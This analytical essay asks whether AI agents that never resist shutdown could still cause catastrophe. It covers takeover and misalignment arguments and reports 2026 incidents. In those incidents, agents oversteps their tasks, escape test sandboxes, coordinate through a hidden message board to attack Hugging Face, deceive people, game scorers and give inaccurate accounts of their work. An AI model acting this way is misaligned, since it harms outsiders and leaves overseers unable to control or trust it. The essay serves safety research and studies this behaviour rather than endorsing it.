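Resistance to shutdown is not a separate factor here, and an agent that does not resist could still do badly on both of these factors. The production agent, for instance, never mentions its broken sensor, and it might be deployed when new models arrive faster than people can test them. But even if AI progress were slow, an existing agent could still do its damage in an afternoon.

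In the model, a misaligned system doesn't automatically cause a catastrophe. On one path to catastrophe, an AI project first gains enough power to overcome any opposition. It could do this by "economic takeover", in which it outgrows its rivals until it produces more than half of the world's output, without seizing anything or attacking anyone. An agent that doesn't resist shutdown could in principle follow this path, although its owners could stop it at any point.

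In another scenario, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, and together they send civilisation irreversibly off course. According to the project, this probably requires a society that depends on AI, as in the electricity network example but across a whole economy, since otherwise people might be able to shut the systems down.

The project's researchers admit that the model treats many questions as more clear-cut than they are. It also leaves out the possibility that people temporarily lose control and then regain it. This probably makes the model overestimate the risk from agents that don't resist shutdown, since they would do nothing to stop people from regaining control later.

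*Dynamical Models of AI Governability*, from the AI research organisation EleutherAI, quantifies a similar race between misbehaviour and correction. It divides the work AI does to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Each kind tends to produce more of itself in the next generation, but cooperative labour sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident. The outcome depends partly on how much misbehaviour people's monitoring covers and how quickly they correct what they find.

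On EleutherAI's central estimates, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, compared with the 10% that it chose, somewhat arbitrarily, as its threshold for high risk. Detection and repair would have to be three to six times more effective to bring the share just under 10%. Halving the accident rate would have a similar effect. But these results assume that all misbehaviour tends to spread to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a fraction of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share stays small. The model is therefore better evidence that detection and repair matter than of how likely people are to lose control.

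### The argument for catastrophe without resistance

To prevent irreversible harm, people must halt an agent before the point of no return, after which halting it no longer prevents the harm. The time to stop runs from the start of a harmful course of action until people have noticed it, decided to act and halted the agent. Suppose waste from the solvent plants reaches an irreversible level after 20 days. If the directors notice on day 12, agree to act on day 18 and halt the last process on day 21, they are a day too late, even if the agent did nothing to slow them down.

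The argument that a non-resisting agent would still be likely to cause a catastrophe has three premises:

1. The agent's goal, pursued without correction, leads to an existential catastrophe.
2. The point of no return comes before people can stop the agent, or stopping it doesn't end the harm, or nobody orders it to stop.
3. Agents this capable could really be non-resisting.

Premise 2 can hold if any one of Carey and Everitt's conditions fails. People may not order the agent to stop, either because they don't see the need or because they depend on it too much to shut it down. If the agent stops but its subagents continue the harm, it is not obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense. If the order comes after the agent has done damage that stopping cannot undo, the agent was not cautious.

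The chance of catastrophe is the chance that the agent's uncorrected goal is catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that people fail to prevent the harm when the goal is of that kind. For catastrophe to be likely, the result must be above 50%:

| Chance that the uncorrected goal is catastrophic | Chance of failing to prevent the harm must be above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 80% | 63% |
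| 70% | 71% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 50% or less | no chance is high enough |

It isn't enough for each premise to be slightly more likely than not. If both were 60% likely and independent, the chance of catastrophe would be only 36%. They may not be independent, though. People would get many warnings if a goal led to catastrophe through a series of visible disasters, but might get none if it led there through one sudden change. So we need to know how often people would fail to stop agents with catastrophic goals, which may differ from how often they would fail to stop agents in general.

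Premise 2 is easier to satisfy than it may look, because shutdown can fail to prevent a catastrophe in several ways. Suppose that, when an agent has a catastrophic goal, there is a 30% chance that people act too late, a 20% chance that nobody orders the shutdown, and a 15% chance that someone orders it in time but the harm continues. If these cases don't overlap, shutdown has a 65% chance of failing, although each case is unlikely on its own.

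People who trust the off switch can rebut the claim that catastrophe is likely by showing that the agent's goal is less than 50% likely to be catastrophic, or that people are less than 50% likely to fail to prevent the harm. Showing that the risk is acceptable is much harder. If half of the agent's possible goals would be catastrophic and people want the chance of catastrophe to be below 2%, they must prevent the harm in more than 96% of the dangerous cases.

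These figures are for a single agent. If each agent had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass 50% at about 70 agents. In practice the chances would not be independent, because copies of one agent share its faults and could fail together, and because people could learn from one agent's small failure before others caused more harm.

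Premise 3 determines whether the result applies to anything people might build. It doesn't enter the multiplication, because "likely" already assumes that the agent exists. The result applies as long as such agents are possible, but a forecast of the actual danger would also require the probability that someone builds one. Premise 3 must also hold for the same agents as premise 1. If agents leave their switches alone only while they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, harmless agents would satisfy premise 3, dangerous agents would satisfy premise 1, and no agent would satisfy both.

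## Whether the ordinary pursuit of a goal can be catastrophic

A non-resisting agent's goal could lead to a catastrophe only if the agent's ordinary work caused the harm. The solvent company's production agent, for example, would have to kill people or permanently ruin their prospects just by making as much solvent as it could.

### Using up what people need

Making solvent takes energy, water, land and raw materials, which people need for other things. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares leads, argues that such needs will bring powerful goal-directed systems into direct conflict with people over resources and control.

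Suppose the company's plants use one ten-thousandth of the world's electricity, and their demand doubles every year. If the total supply stayed the same, they would use about a tenth of it after ten years and all of it after a little over thirteen. The agent might do this legally, by outbidding farms and hospitals. It might also steal electricity, since an agent that doesn't resist shutdown can still break the law.

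Growth like this would be easy to notice, because electricity prices would rise for years before the shortage killed large numbers of people. The directors could press the button at any time during those years. Consumption threatens everyone only if the agent grows far faster than this, or if people see what is happening and let it continue.

### Harm that the goal leaves out

In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Stuart Russell wrote that if a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The result can be very bad for people who care about one of those other variables.

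The production agent might have 100 units of money to divide between making solvent and cleaning its waste. Each unit spent on production adds 1 point of output. Untreated waste does 100 points of damage to the river, and each unit spent on cleaning prevents 20 points of damage. The directors would spend 5 units on cleaning and 95 on production, for a total of 95 points. The agent spends all 100 on production, which adds 5 points of output but reduces the directors' total to zero. It would do the same if the damage were a million points, because cleaning adds nothing to its score.

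An agent endangers things its goal omits only if changing them helps it achieve the goal. The production agent has no reason to repaint the directors' offices. But as its operations grow, it has reason to change more things. A single factory competes with the fish in one river for water, while factories covering a continent would compete with its farms and forests for land.

The danger also depends on how capable the agent is. MIRI warns that many goals are safe for a weak system but dangerous for a sufficiently capable one, because designers can't predict what strategies it will think of. A human manager with the same instruction would mostly choose among processes whose wastes chemists already understand, whereas the production agent might invent one whose waste nobody has studied. Such a waste is a more plausible way for one company to endanger everyone than buying up the world's electricity.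 It would still take bad luck, because most industrial poisons do their worst damage near the source, and an agent with no interest in killing anyone would have to stumble on one that spread worldwide and killed people almost everywhere.

Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, considers an AI that aims for the wrong state of the world much more dangerous than one that does only incidental or accidental damage. An accident does not tend to continue when circumstances change. The production agent's damage is incidental to its goal, but it would continue because the agent would keep pursuing that goal. If its river became too polluted to cool its machines, the agent would look for another river.

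### Success by the wrong measure

An agent can also do what its score rewards without doing what people wanted. The directors might measure output with a flow meter at the end of each production line, and the agent might discover that it can pump the same solvent past the meter repeatedly. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), host Spencer Greenberg mentions a similar result from a video game, in which an AI that was supposed to win a race found that it could score by going in circles.

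Failures like these can be fairly harmless. The company would lose money on the solvent pumped in circles, but the river would be cleaner than if the agent had made more solvent. Danger arises when the easiest way to raise the score involves doing something to people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI trained to win people's approval. With more power than it had in training, it might do best by drugging people so that they express happiness. If the production agent were scored on the directors' satisfaction, it could have the same reason to drug them. Drugged directors would be less likely to notice that they should stop the agent, even though it would be drugging them to raise their ratings and not to avoid shutdown.

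Training can also give an agent a different goal from the one its developers intended. In an October 2025 interview with Greenberg, Soares compared AI training to human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but the same taste led their descendants to invent junk food. Similarly, if developers reward a chatbot whenever users give it a thumbs-up, it may learn to help people or to flatter them. The two look alike until the chatbot talks to someone whom flattery can seriously hurt.

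MIRI regards this as the more basic problem. It thinks developers are so far from being able to give a superintelligence a particular goal that they couldn't even cause a catastrophe by choosing a careless one. On this view, the production agent is an unrealistically favourable example because its goal is at least related to solvent.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that almost any goal would be lethal in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In the interview, Greenberg summarised the worry as being that powerful minds without good intentions might do things that kill us. Soares thought this was slightly off. He said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

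Soares's argument doesn't require the AI to hate or fear people. A superintelligence would want something, and it could rearrange the world to get more of it. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so the best arrangement for its purposes would almost never include them. In his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and he thinks the remaining ones are here because people enjoy having them around. A superintelligence that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

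MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive effort to prevent it. This estimate covers systems that fight attempts to shut them down or change their goals, as MIRI expects a superintelligence to do, so it doesn't apply to agents that don't resist.

*The problem* also argues in general terms that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world a superintelligence might aim for are incompatible with human life. That may be true across the full range of possible goals, but training does not pick from that range at random. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a critique of the book, points out that developers begin by training models on an enormous amount of human writing. The models therefore learn early what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean, which makes such ideas more likely to shape what they want.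 Evolution could not have pointed our ancestors at reproductive fitness in this way because they had no concept of it. But Carlsmith also thinks it quite plausible that the motives of AIs built with current methods will remain strange in important ways.

### Goals with a limit

An agent might need few resources if the directors asked for 10,000 tonnes of solvent this year instead of as much as possible, but Soares (2017) argued that limiting the goal in this way is less of a safeguard than it looks. His talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* uses the modest task of filling a cauldron. If an agent scores 1 point when the cauldron is full and nothing otherwise, it can always improve its expected score by becoming more certain that the cauldron is full. Raising its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 points. If nothing else affects its score, even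 that gain is better than stopping, however much the extra effort harms other people.

Designers could respond by limiting how hard the agent tries as well as how much it makes. They might tell it to stop once it is 99% confident of having made the 10,000 tonnes, and cap its spending. An agent that really had this goal would have no reason to cover a continent with plants. It could still poison a river during its ordinary work, but it would no longer be under pressure to take over everything.

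The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review, says the book it reviews assumes, without stating it, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer thinks the book barely argues for this assumption, and suggests as a counterexample a system that is superhumanly good at answering questions honestly.

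MIRI argues for something close to the premise in *The Problem*. It holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since a system has to keep working towards the result as obstacles come up. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans whenever someone blocks them. But Stockfish pursues only checkmate, and nothing after the game or off the board. MIRI's argument therefore gives a reason to expect persistence within a task, but doesn't settle whether the task must be open-ended.

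Customers may want agents with open-ended goals anyway. A company that could buy an agent to make 10,000 tonnes and stop might prefer one that keeps finding ways to grow. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends partly on what customers ask for, which can't be deduced from a theorem about intelligence.

### Goals that include some concern for people

Most agents would probably care about several things, and concern for people might be one of them. Even a slight concern might be enough to protect people, depending on the form it takes. Suppose an agent controls all the available resources. It gives people a share *p* and uses the rest for solvent, and *w* is the small weight it places on people. If it values every bit of people's share equally, its score is:

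*score = (1 − p) + w × p*

For any *w* below 1, the agent does best by giving people nothing, because each unit of resources adds more to the score as solvent. But the agent might care a great deal about people having something and progressively less about each further increase. A logarithm has this shape:

*score = (1 − p) + w × ln(p)*

Now the best choice is *p = w*. With a weight of one millionth, people keep a millionth of everything. If the agent's reach is limited to the Earth, they keep about 150 square kilometres of land, and nearly everyone would die. If it extends to a galaxy, they keep at least 100,000 stars.

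In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares a little about people. They doubt that it would care in a way that turned out well for them. An agent that wanted to preserve people might first edit them to suit its other preferences, as people might edit agonising parasites out of nature if they could. An agent that wanted to give people what they asked for might destroy everyone the first time someone asked it to. Another might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. People would survive in some of these futures, but they would still be existential catastrophes because humanity could never become anything better. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and accept that people could in principle build an AI that cares in the right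 way.

Their examples all involve an agent that redesigns the whole world. An agent that leaves most of the world alone needs a much less precise concern for people, perhaps only a firm refusal to do certain things. Carlsmith's main objection rests on this difference. He grants that if AIs pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject dangerous options, and that such AIs can have fairly odd motives without causing disaster. He notes that image classifiers can be fooled in ways that people can't, and may still be reliable enough to use.

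Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of motives that affect whether an AI turns on people: how satisfied it is with its best harmless option, how strongly it is inhibited from the harmful ones, how much it dislikes the results of a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power that success would bring. The production agent might want power very much and still be safe if its inhibitions were strong enough. For example, it could be dishonest about its sensors but refuse to poison a town. Such an agent is incorrigible, but its goals taken together might not be catastrophic.

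Inhibitions work best against acts the agent recognises as forbidden. Carlsmith acknowledges the danger of a "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest alternative that an agent's scruples don't rule out. The production agent might refuse to release waste it knew to be lethal but see no reason to test the waste from a new process. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances for power. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make later ones safer.

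### When people fight back

If a plan hurts millions of people, they have a reason to stop it. Farmers would refuse to sell their land, courts would freeze the company's accounts, and everyone would pressure the directors to use the shutdown button. The production agent won't stop the directors from using it, and a ruinous plan may well fail unless the agent defends it. This objection is mostly about whether people would stop the agent in time, but it also leaves fewer ways for its work to be catastrophic. A long, visible campaign to turn the world into solvent plants would work only if people let it continue.

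An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may even make this easier, because it has no reason to hide its plans from the directors for fear of being stopped. It might still hide them from a regulator who could close one of its plants, and this might mislead the directors too.

The agent can also oppose people without resisting shutdown, for example by bribing the regulator, evicting the farmers or hiring guards to keep protesters out of its plants. MIRI argues that an agent with a goal treats people in its way as obstacles, just as it would a wall, and treats shutdown as another obstacle. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise trace gaining power and avoiding shutdown to the same source. An agent that does not resist shutdown makes an exception for that obstacle, but still treats people in its way as obstacles.

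On a small scale, the agent can gather resources, such as by buying a warehouse, without affecting anyone's ability to stop it. On a large scale, gathering resources starts to have the same effects as resistance. If the agent takes over a power station to run its plants, it also controls the power that a technician might have cut to stop it. If it kills people for their land, nobody may be left to press the shutdown button. The agent would do both even if neither affected its chance of being shut down, so neither is active resistance.

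In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests another motive of this kind. A superintelligence might find it easier to take people apart than to secure all its infrastructure against the next superintelligence they build. The production agent could likewise attack people to protect its output from a rival they might build, which would compete for its raw materials, even though it would still be willing to let them switch it off.

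An agent can therefore gather resources without any motive to resist shutdown and still end up preventing it. The lack of that motive helps people only if they press the shutdown button before the agent controls whatever the button depends on. It is also uncertain whether an agent would take that much control, because a means can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, as Thorstad argued about survival.

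### Agents that overstep their tasks

No current agent can do what Soares describes, but experiments can show how agents treat people and property outside their tasks. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations.

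| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task. No agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems. In the terms used here, this is overstepping without any sign of active resistance.

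The percentages are poor guides to everyday behaviour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Mistakes in the set-up also led some agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going outside it. These mistakes cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. The 19 actions were not independent either. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

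AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulation that touched no real systems. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, and the test measured how often a model completed one on targets outside its task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack.

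GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent can therefore consult its overseers and still do what they would have forbidden. AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

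However, in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. Both results can be right. A model may respect limits better in ordinary work and still break them more often when given a hard security problem with its filters off, partly because it is more capable of completing an attack.

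### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In OpenAI's own tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

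Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult. In deciding to pause the release, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Such a trade-off would follow from MIRI's argument that the same tendency to get round obstacles makes an agent both useful and dangerous. But one model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and developers may learn to make agents useful without making them dangerous.

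OpenAI planned to train the system underlying the shelved model further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The production agent does something similar when it fails to mention its broken sensor.

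### From overstepping to catastrophe

These cases are evidence that giving an agent a limited task does not by itself limit what the agent does to complete it. Solving a security challenge is a very narrow goal, yet agents pursuing it tried to deceive strangers. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during another evaluation.

The harm was nevertheless nowhere near an existential catastrophe. AISI found no real-world harm from its July runs, though it warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the malicious code had got through, the likely result would have been compromised computers, which people could have repaired. A catastrophe would need an agent that could do irreversible damage to nearly everyone, and a goal that made such damage worthwhile. Carlsmith, writing before these incidents,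 observed that AIs had so far misbehaved mostly for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task, and that nobody had yet seen an especially worrying case of one going rogue for a strange long-term goal. The AISI runs fit this pattern. He also complains that people often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. In 112 of the 122 runs, AISI found no unsanctioned action.

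AI agents are getting closer to being able to cause a catastrophe faster than they are getting closer to having goals that would lead them to cause one. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had told the models to break in, so the test measured skill and involved no overstepping. The network also had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An agent that could break into a company's network without those advantages would still be far from being able to kill everyone, and it would need some reason to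 go further after achieving its goal.

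## Whether the order to stop would come in time

Even if the production agent's goal would eventually lead to a catastrophe, the directors could prevent it by pressing the button before the catastrophe becomes unavoidable. How soon they press it depends much more on people than on the button.

### The stages of the time to stop

To stop a harmful agent, people must notice that something is wrong, trace it to the agent, decide to stop the agent, and then halt it. The time to stop is the total:

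*time to stop = noticing + attributing + deciding + halting*

Directors can sometimes skip tracing the cause by stopping every machine whenever a reading looks odd, but they will lose a lot of production to false alarms.

In a slow case, the production agent might adopt a process whose by-product builds up in the air worldwide. After ten years there would be enough of it to ruin harvests for centuries. Scientists detect the by-product after four years and need two more to trace it to the company's plants. The directors argue for another two years before they press the button. The plants shut down within a week, almost two years before the by-product would have reached the level that ruins harvests.

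The agent might cause irreversible harm quickly. For example, it might breed a microbe that turns plants into solvent, start the first batch, and open the vents to cool the tanks 36 hours later. The microbe would then escape and spread through the world's crops, and nobody could recall it. Whether the directors stop the agent before it opens the vents depends on how they check the air inside the factory.

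| Stage | Slow case | Fast case, weekly inspection | Fast case, continuous sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 years | 5 days | 30 minutes |
| Attributing | 2 years | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Deciding | 2 years | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Halting | 1 week | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to stop | about 8 years | about 6 days | under 4 hours |
| Point of no return | 10 years | 36 hours | 36 hours |
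| In time? | Yes | No | Yes |

A faster switch would not change any of these results. Resistance can make the halting stage very long, so its absence removes a serious danger, but the directors still have to get through the other stages. In the slow case, they would be too late if they argued for five years instead of two, or if nobody had a reason to look for the by-product until harvests failed in the twelfth year, however quickly they acted after that.

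The average time to stop can be misleading. Suppose the continuous sensor recognises four out of five dangerous microbes, and the weekly inspection finds the rest. The average is then about 33 hours, which is less than the 36 hours available, but the directors are still too late one time in five.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had to stop a malfunctioning order router, a program that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges and that had no desire to keep running. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router sent out millions of orders in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It settled the case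 without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The fault was in an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this program when an order was complete, without retesting the program. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old program started up and kept buying and selling because the counter no longer stopped it.

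Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position growing in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new trades came from.

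Knight had also given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They tried to find and fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those servers too. More than two hours passed between the first e-mail and the last of the orders, even though the router did not obstruct anyone.

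The case also partly supports people who trust off switches, because ordinary precautions could have prevented the loss. The SEC found that a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. An automatic cut-off could have halted the router before anyone understood the fault.

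### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike Knight's router, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could look for another route when someone blocked the first. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and use weaknesses in software. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

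OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and agents with these tasks searched for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another and reach the internet through a shared server that supplied software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, and they concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

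The attack was one of several episodes that took people different lengths of time to discover. The dates below come from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, except the date of OpenAI's first public talk about the message board, which comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| What the agents did | Start | Discovery | Halt | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
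| Left one another notes on a shared server | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 July | 5 August |
| Took administrator control of that server | 26 June | Warning signs on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | 5 July | August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Took wider control of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | 20 July | 5 August |

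OpenAI's first serious delay came in deciding whether to stop the test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board. OpenAI says its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept going until their traffic made the server unavailable on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server, and they took it offline.

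OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board. The SEC had similarly criticised Knight, which lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 through a mistake with test data, then made changes to prevent that exact problem without looking for others like it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

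The attack on Hugging Face also shows how long attribution can take. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two and a half days after they broke in, but did not know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says it had not identified the model behind them. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data, unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when the stolen credentials it had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

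Hugging Face stopped the harm to itself a week before anyone knew which agents to switch off. A victim can sometimes protect itself by shutting an agent out, but the agent can still do harm elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's unreleased models used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server.

Stopping the models also took more than a week, even though OpenAI owned them and controlled the systems they ran on. OpenAI stopped the running tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, it had reports that all work using that family of research models had shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

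### Whether the agents resisted being stopped

OpenAI's account of the incident does not describe any agent trying to prevent its own shutdown. This is only moderate evidence that none tried, because the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on for the outside investigation did not include resistance to shutdown.

Some of METR's findings suggest that the agents cared little about their own survival. Agents often agreed, sometimes under pressure from other agents, to experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to gather information for the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Others tried to trigger resets that would have wiped their recent memory, hoping this would also erase the evidence that they had cheated.

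The agents' repeated return to the internet is harder to classify. Removing an agent's access is one way to switch it off, so an agent that regains access to keep going is resisting. But the agents had been looking for ways onto the internet since May, before OpenAI closed any of them, because access helped with their tasks. They would probably have looked for it even if it had not affected whether anyone could stop them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this evidence, the agents look incorrigible but not resistant to shutdown, yet people still needed more than three weeks after the 27 June alert to shut down the test for good.

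The harm was far from catastrophic. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The agents also ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In an early experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

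These dates are some evidence of how long it takes to stop an agent, but not of when a catastrophe would become irreversible. A delay of days or weeks would leave plenty of time to prevent a disaster that developed visibly over years, but would be far too long for one that became irreversible in 36 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

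These delays may not be typical. Known cases leave out incidents that nobody has discovered, so they may make discovery look faster than it is. But a company that stops an agent within minutes may never publish a report about it, which would make discovery look slower than it is.

### Why people may notice harm late

An agent that doesn't resist shutdown may still have no reason to tell people that something is going wrong. Reporting the attack would not have raised any agent's score. METR found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. In OpenAI's account, no agent told people about the trouble, and people learned of it from monitoring tools, a crashed server, their own observations and the victim.

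The agents' work can also be too fast and complicated for people to follow. Once agents could run their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, they gained high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

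The investigators' AI agents made mistakes that took time to discover, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that these agents had misled the investigators. AI analysis worked better for Hugging Face, which did in hours what would usually take days. But the first commercial models it tried refused to help, because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

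The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's acknowledgment that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months. People who wait for a full explanation before stopping an agent may therefore wait a long time. Stopping the agent first and investigating later is usually safer, as long as stopping it does little harm.

Harm may also look like success. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it exactly. It received a reward for a correct answer, which made it more likely to do the same kind of thing again.

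Something similar almost happened with ExploitGym. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agents were unusually good at the test. The production agent's directors could make the same mistake if output rose sharply after the agent adopted a cheap process that produced poisonous waste.

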